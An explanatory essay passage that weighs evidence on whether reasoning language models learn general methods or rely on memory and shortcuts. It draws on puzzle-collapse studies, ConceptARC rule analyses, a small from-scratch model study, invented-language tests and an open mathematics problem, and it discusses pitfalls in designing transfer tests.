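When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, because programs for this puzzle are common in training data. The blogger Goedecke uses the same fact to argue that giving models the algorithm didn't help because they already knew it. Apple's similar result on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, weakens that explanation.

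A model could also use the right method and still make occasional errors. If it gets each move wrong 1% of the time, it will finish the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time (0.99³¹) but the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's method and error rate per move stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues eliminated errors from random sampling by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. It could still have made other kinds of errors. But a 1% error rate can't explain the River Crossing failures, since it would leave a 90% chance of completing 11 moves.

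Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, and the model still began to struggle at around eight disks. It did worse when two copies of it took turns. The copies often made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

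Long answers alone don't make a model fail. On River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles that took up to 200 moves, with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. A simple routine solves these puzzles: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the steps repeat. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

Apple's results are good evidence that the 2025 models couldn't apply a known procedure reliably as the puzzles grew. They are weaker evidence that the models had no general method, because a person who understands the Tower of Hanoi might also lose track somewhere in 255 moves.

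### Whether newer models still collapse

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results reflected an oddity in how developers had trained older models, and that GPT-5.5 and later models don't have the problem. He added that the results would be worth revisiting. He may well be right, but no one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

The closest evidence comes from slightly older models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, with GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 among the models tested. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. On Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all 60 puzzles at the three lower levels and none of the 20 at the highest. These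 results show that the pattern also appears in newer models than those Apple tested, but they can't refute a claim about GPT-5.5.

Kambhampati calls the limit on how far a model can follow steps its "inference horizon", and thinks newer models have extended it, usually without learning the underlying algorithm. Rerunning Apple's puzzles at their original sizes couldn't test this, because a model with a longer horizon would pass even if it hadn't learned the algorithm. Researchers would need to keep enlarging the puzzles until the model failed, then check whether its success rate fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. They would also need unfamiliar puzzles, because newer models may have trained on Apple's since the paper came out.

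### Right grids from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule it used, then judge whether that rule would work on other problems. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles use simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

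The models received the grids either as images or as text in which digits from 0 to 9 stood for colours. They had to give the new grid and a rule in words. The researchers classed each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the idea) or incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test.

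These results are for models that could also run Python code:

| Model | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People working from images got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their right answers had an unintended or incorrect rule. The gap may be somewhat smaller or larger than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind those answers.

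A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids and found that they matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence, though a model could still find the grid one way and describe a different rule that fits it.

Compared with the rules the models gave, accuracy overstated their ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images, where they often found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. They had particular trouble working out the size of the grid from an image. The 29.2% accuracy of o3 with images therefore understates how often it understood the puzzle.

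Beger and colleagues also tested transfer directly on ARC-AGI-1, the better-known benchmark that ConceptARC resembles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle's logic unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest the model had overfitted to the digits, but unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for it to read. It kept about four fifths of its score, so most of its ability didn't depend on the digits.

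### Ten tests of the same rule

A model that relies on a shortcut can easily get one test grid right but is less likely to get ten right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. Models can't answer these by remembering the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

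If a model had the right rule for 63% of the puzzles and applied it perfectly, it would solve 63% of them completely. If it had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve only about 1%. The actual result lies between these, so the model seems to have found rules that worked for every grid in some puzzles but only some of the grids in others. Mistakes in applying a correct rule would also lower the number of complete solutions.

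Mondorf and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to cluster even when their rules and settings differed. They clustered more by operation than by the broader ideas, such as "inside and outside", that the puzzles were meant to test. This suggests that the models represent something more general than individual puzzles, but it doesn't establish that they use those representations to find the answer.

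### A small model with known training data

Researchers at Arizona State University trained a model from scratch so that they knew what was in its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes how they tested it on changes in task, length and format. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* explains the tasks. One shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns A into N, and another rotates the letters of a word, turning APPLE into EAPPL.

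The model did badly when the researchers trained it on one rule and tested it on another. After training on four-letter words, it also failed on words of three or five letters, sometimes adding or removing letters to get back to four. Meaningless extra tokens in the input also disrupted its answers. The researchers concluded that reasoning in language models is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data.

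Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the model had only about 600,000 parameters, far too few to support conclusions about large reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed letter rules is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Real reasoning models do both in natural language, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". He also notes that the study doesn't compare the model with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

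The objection about size is the strongest, because in the maze experiments described earlier, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters behaved quite differently from small models trained from scratch. The lack of a human comparison matters less for the claim that this model failed to transfer, which doesn't depend on how people perform. The study shows that a model can write good traces on familiar problems without having learned a method that carries over to unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

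### Languages that go against familiar patterns

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used tasks on which familiar word patterns often point to the wrong answer. They described, in ordinary English, invented languages with rare or unknown features, and gave no examples of the output. A model that relied only on which words usually appear together should do badly, while one that had represented the instructions should at least shift its output toward what they describe.

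They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. Most rules came in three wordings, in case a model was reacting to the phrasing. Every rule had at least one model that clearly followed it, and for most rules most of the models did. Some outputs matched the answer key of a difficult translation task exactly.

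Zimmerman and colleagues' results are good evidence against the idea that surface patterns explain everything language models do. They claim only that the models show some abstraction based on meaning, not human-like understanding or general reasoning. A few clear successes are enough to support that, even if the models often fail. But the tasks test whether models can follow strange instructions, not whether reinforcement learning taught them to reason, and most of the models weren't reasoning models.

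### Open problems have no stored answer

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this famous problem in one shot. Nobody had solved it before, so the model couldn't have recalled the solution, and no earlier reward could have depended on it.

This is much stronger evidence of reasoning than success on a new set of competition problems would be. OpenAI may well have rewarded the model for solving other mathematical problems, but a shortcut that works on those is unlikely to produce a valid proof of something new. Quanta Magazine also mentions 67 problems for which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions. The improved solutions are better evidence than the rediscovered ones, which the AI might have seen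 in training.

Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieved known techniques and combined them. Perhaps it did, but mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. If retrieval can produce a valid argument that nobody had found by combining such techniques, it does much of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning, and part of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "reasoning" means.

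The proof doesn't show that the model's trace describes how it found the solution, and neither does the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. We also can't infer from one success how often the model succeeds on open problems. When an AI system includes software that guides the model or checks its attempts, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does with Lean, some of the credit belongs to that software.

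### When the test causes the failure

A model can fail a transfer test for reasons unrelated to its method. The impossible River Crossing puzzles are the clearest case. Lawsen raises a subtler one about Blocks World, where Apple's prompt asked for the smallest number of moves but the checker accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instructions might have spent effort on minimizing moves, which the test didn't measure.

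GPT-5's results on a puzzle called Solo also look suspicious. It solved all five trivial puzzles, none of the five easy ones, all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. It wrote only about 800 tokens on the easy puzzles, compared with about 18,000 on the hard ones. Greater difficulty can't explain this pattern, but a misread format or a fault in the easy puzzles could.

Before attributing a failure to poor reasoning, researchers can confirm that each problem has a solution and give the model an easy problem in the same format. If the answer is a list of 255 moves, they can have the model copy out a list of that length. A model that can't do this may fail the puzzle even if its method is correct. Asking for the rule as well as the answer, as Beger and colleagues did, helps distinguish a wrong rule from a mistake in applying the right one.

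A model may fail on a problem that uses unfamiliar conventions, such as an invented notation, because it has misunderstood a symbol. Researchers can first test whether the model can explain the notation or use it on a simple problem. They should report failures on this test separately, since dropping them could make the model look better than it is.

### When nobody outside knows what was rewarded

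A transfer test depends on knowing which problems are new to the model, and outsiders rarely know this for closed models because developers seldom publish the problems they used in reinforcement learning. A model may solve a strange puzzle because its training included thousands like it. It may also fail for lack of practice with that kind of puzzle, even if it has a good general method for mathematics. Goedecke makes this point about Apple's study, noting that developers deliberately trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, not puzzles.

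Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that, without knowing a model's training data, they can't say which of their puzzles is harder for it, so they mostly compare sizes of the same puzzle. They also found that people did better on the 2025 AIME competition problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training, though the scores alone can't establish this.

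Testing a model on problems written after its release rules out the kind of contamination found in Qwen2.5, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of problem. This applies to the 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, because similar puzzles have been public since 2019. Open weights don't let researchers check for such training unless the developer also publishes the training data.

Researchers who need to know exactly which problems are new to a model can train their own, as the Arizona State group did, or use a fully open one such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data. They can then leave one kind of problem out of the reward and test on it. However, results from these models may not apply to the strongest closed ones.

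With a closed model, researchers can change one feature of a problem at a time and measure how much the score falls, as Beger and colleagues did with symbols. This can show that the model depends on a particular notation, even if researchers don't have its full training history. Private test problems also help, provided the developer can't keep them after the first test and train on them. Developers could help most by publishing a list of the kinds of tasks they rewarded, even if they kept the problems secret. An outside group could then choose tasks that aren't on the list.
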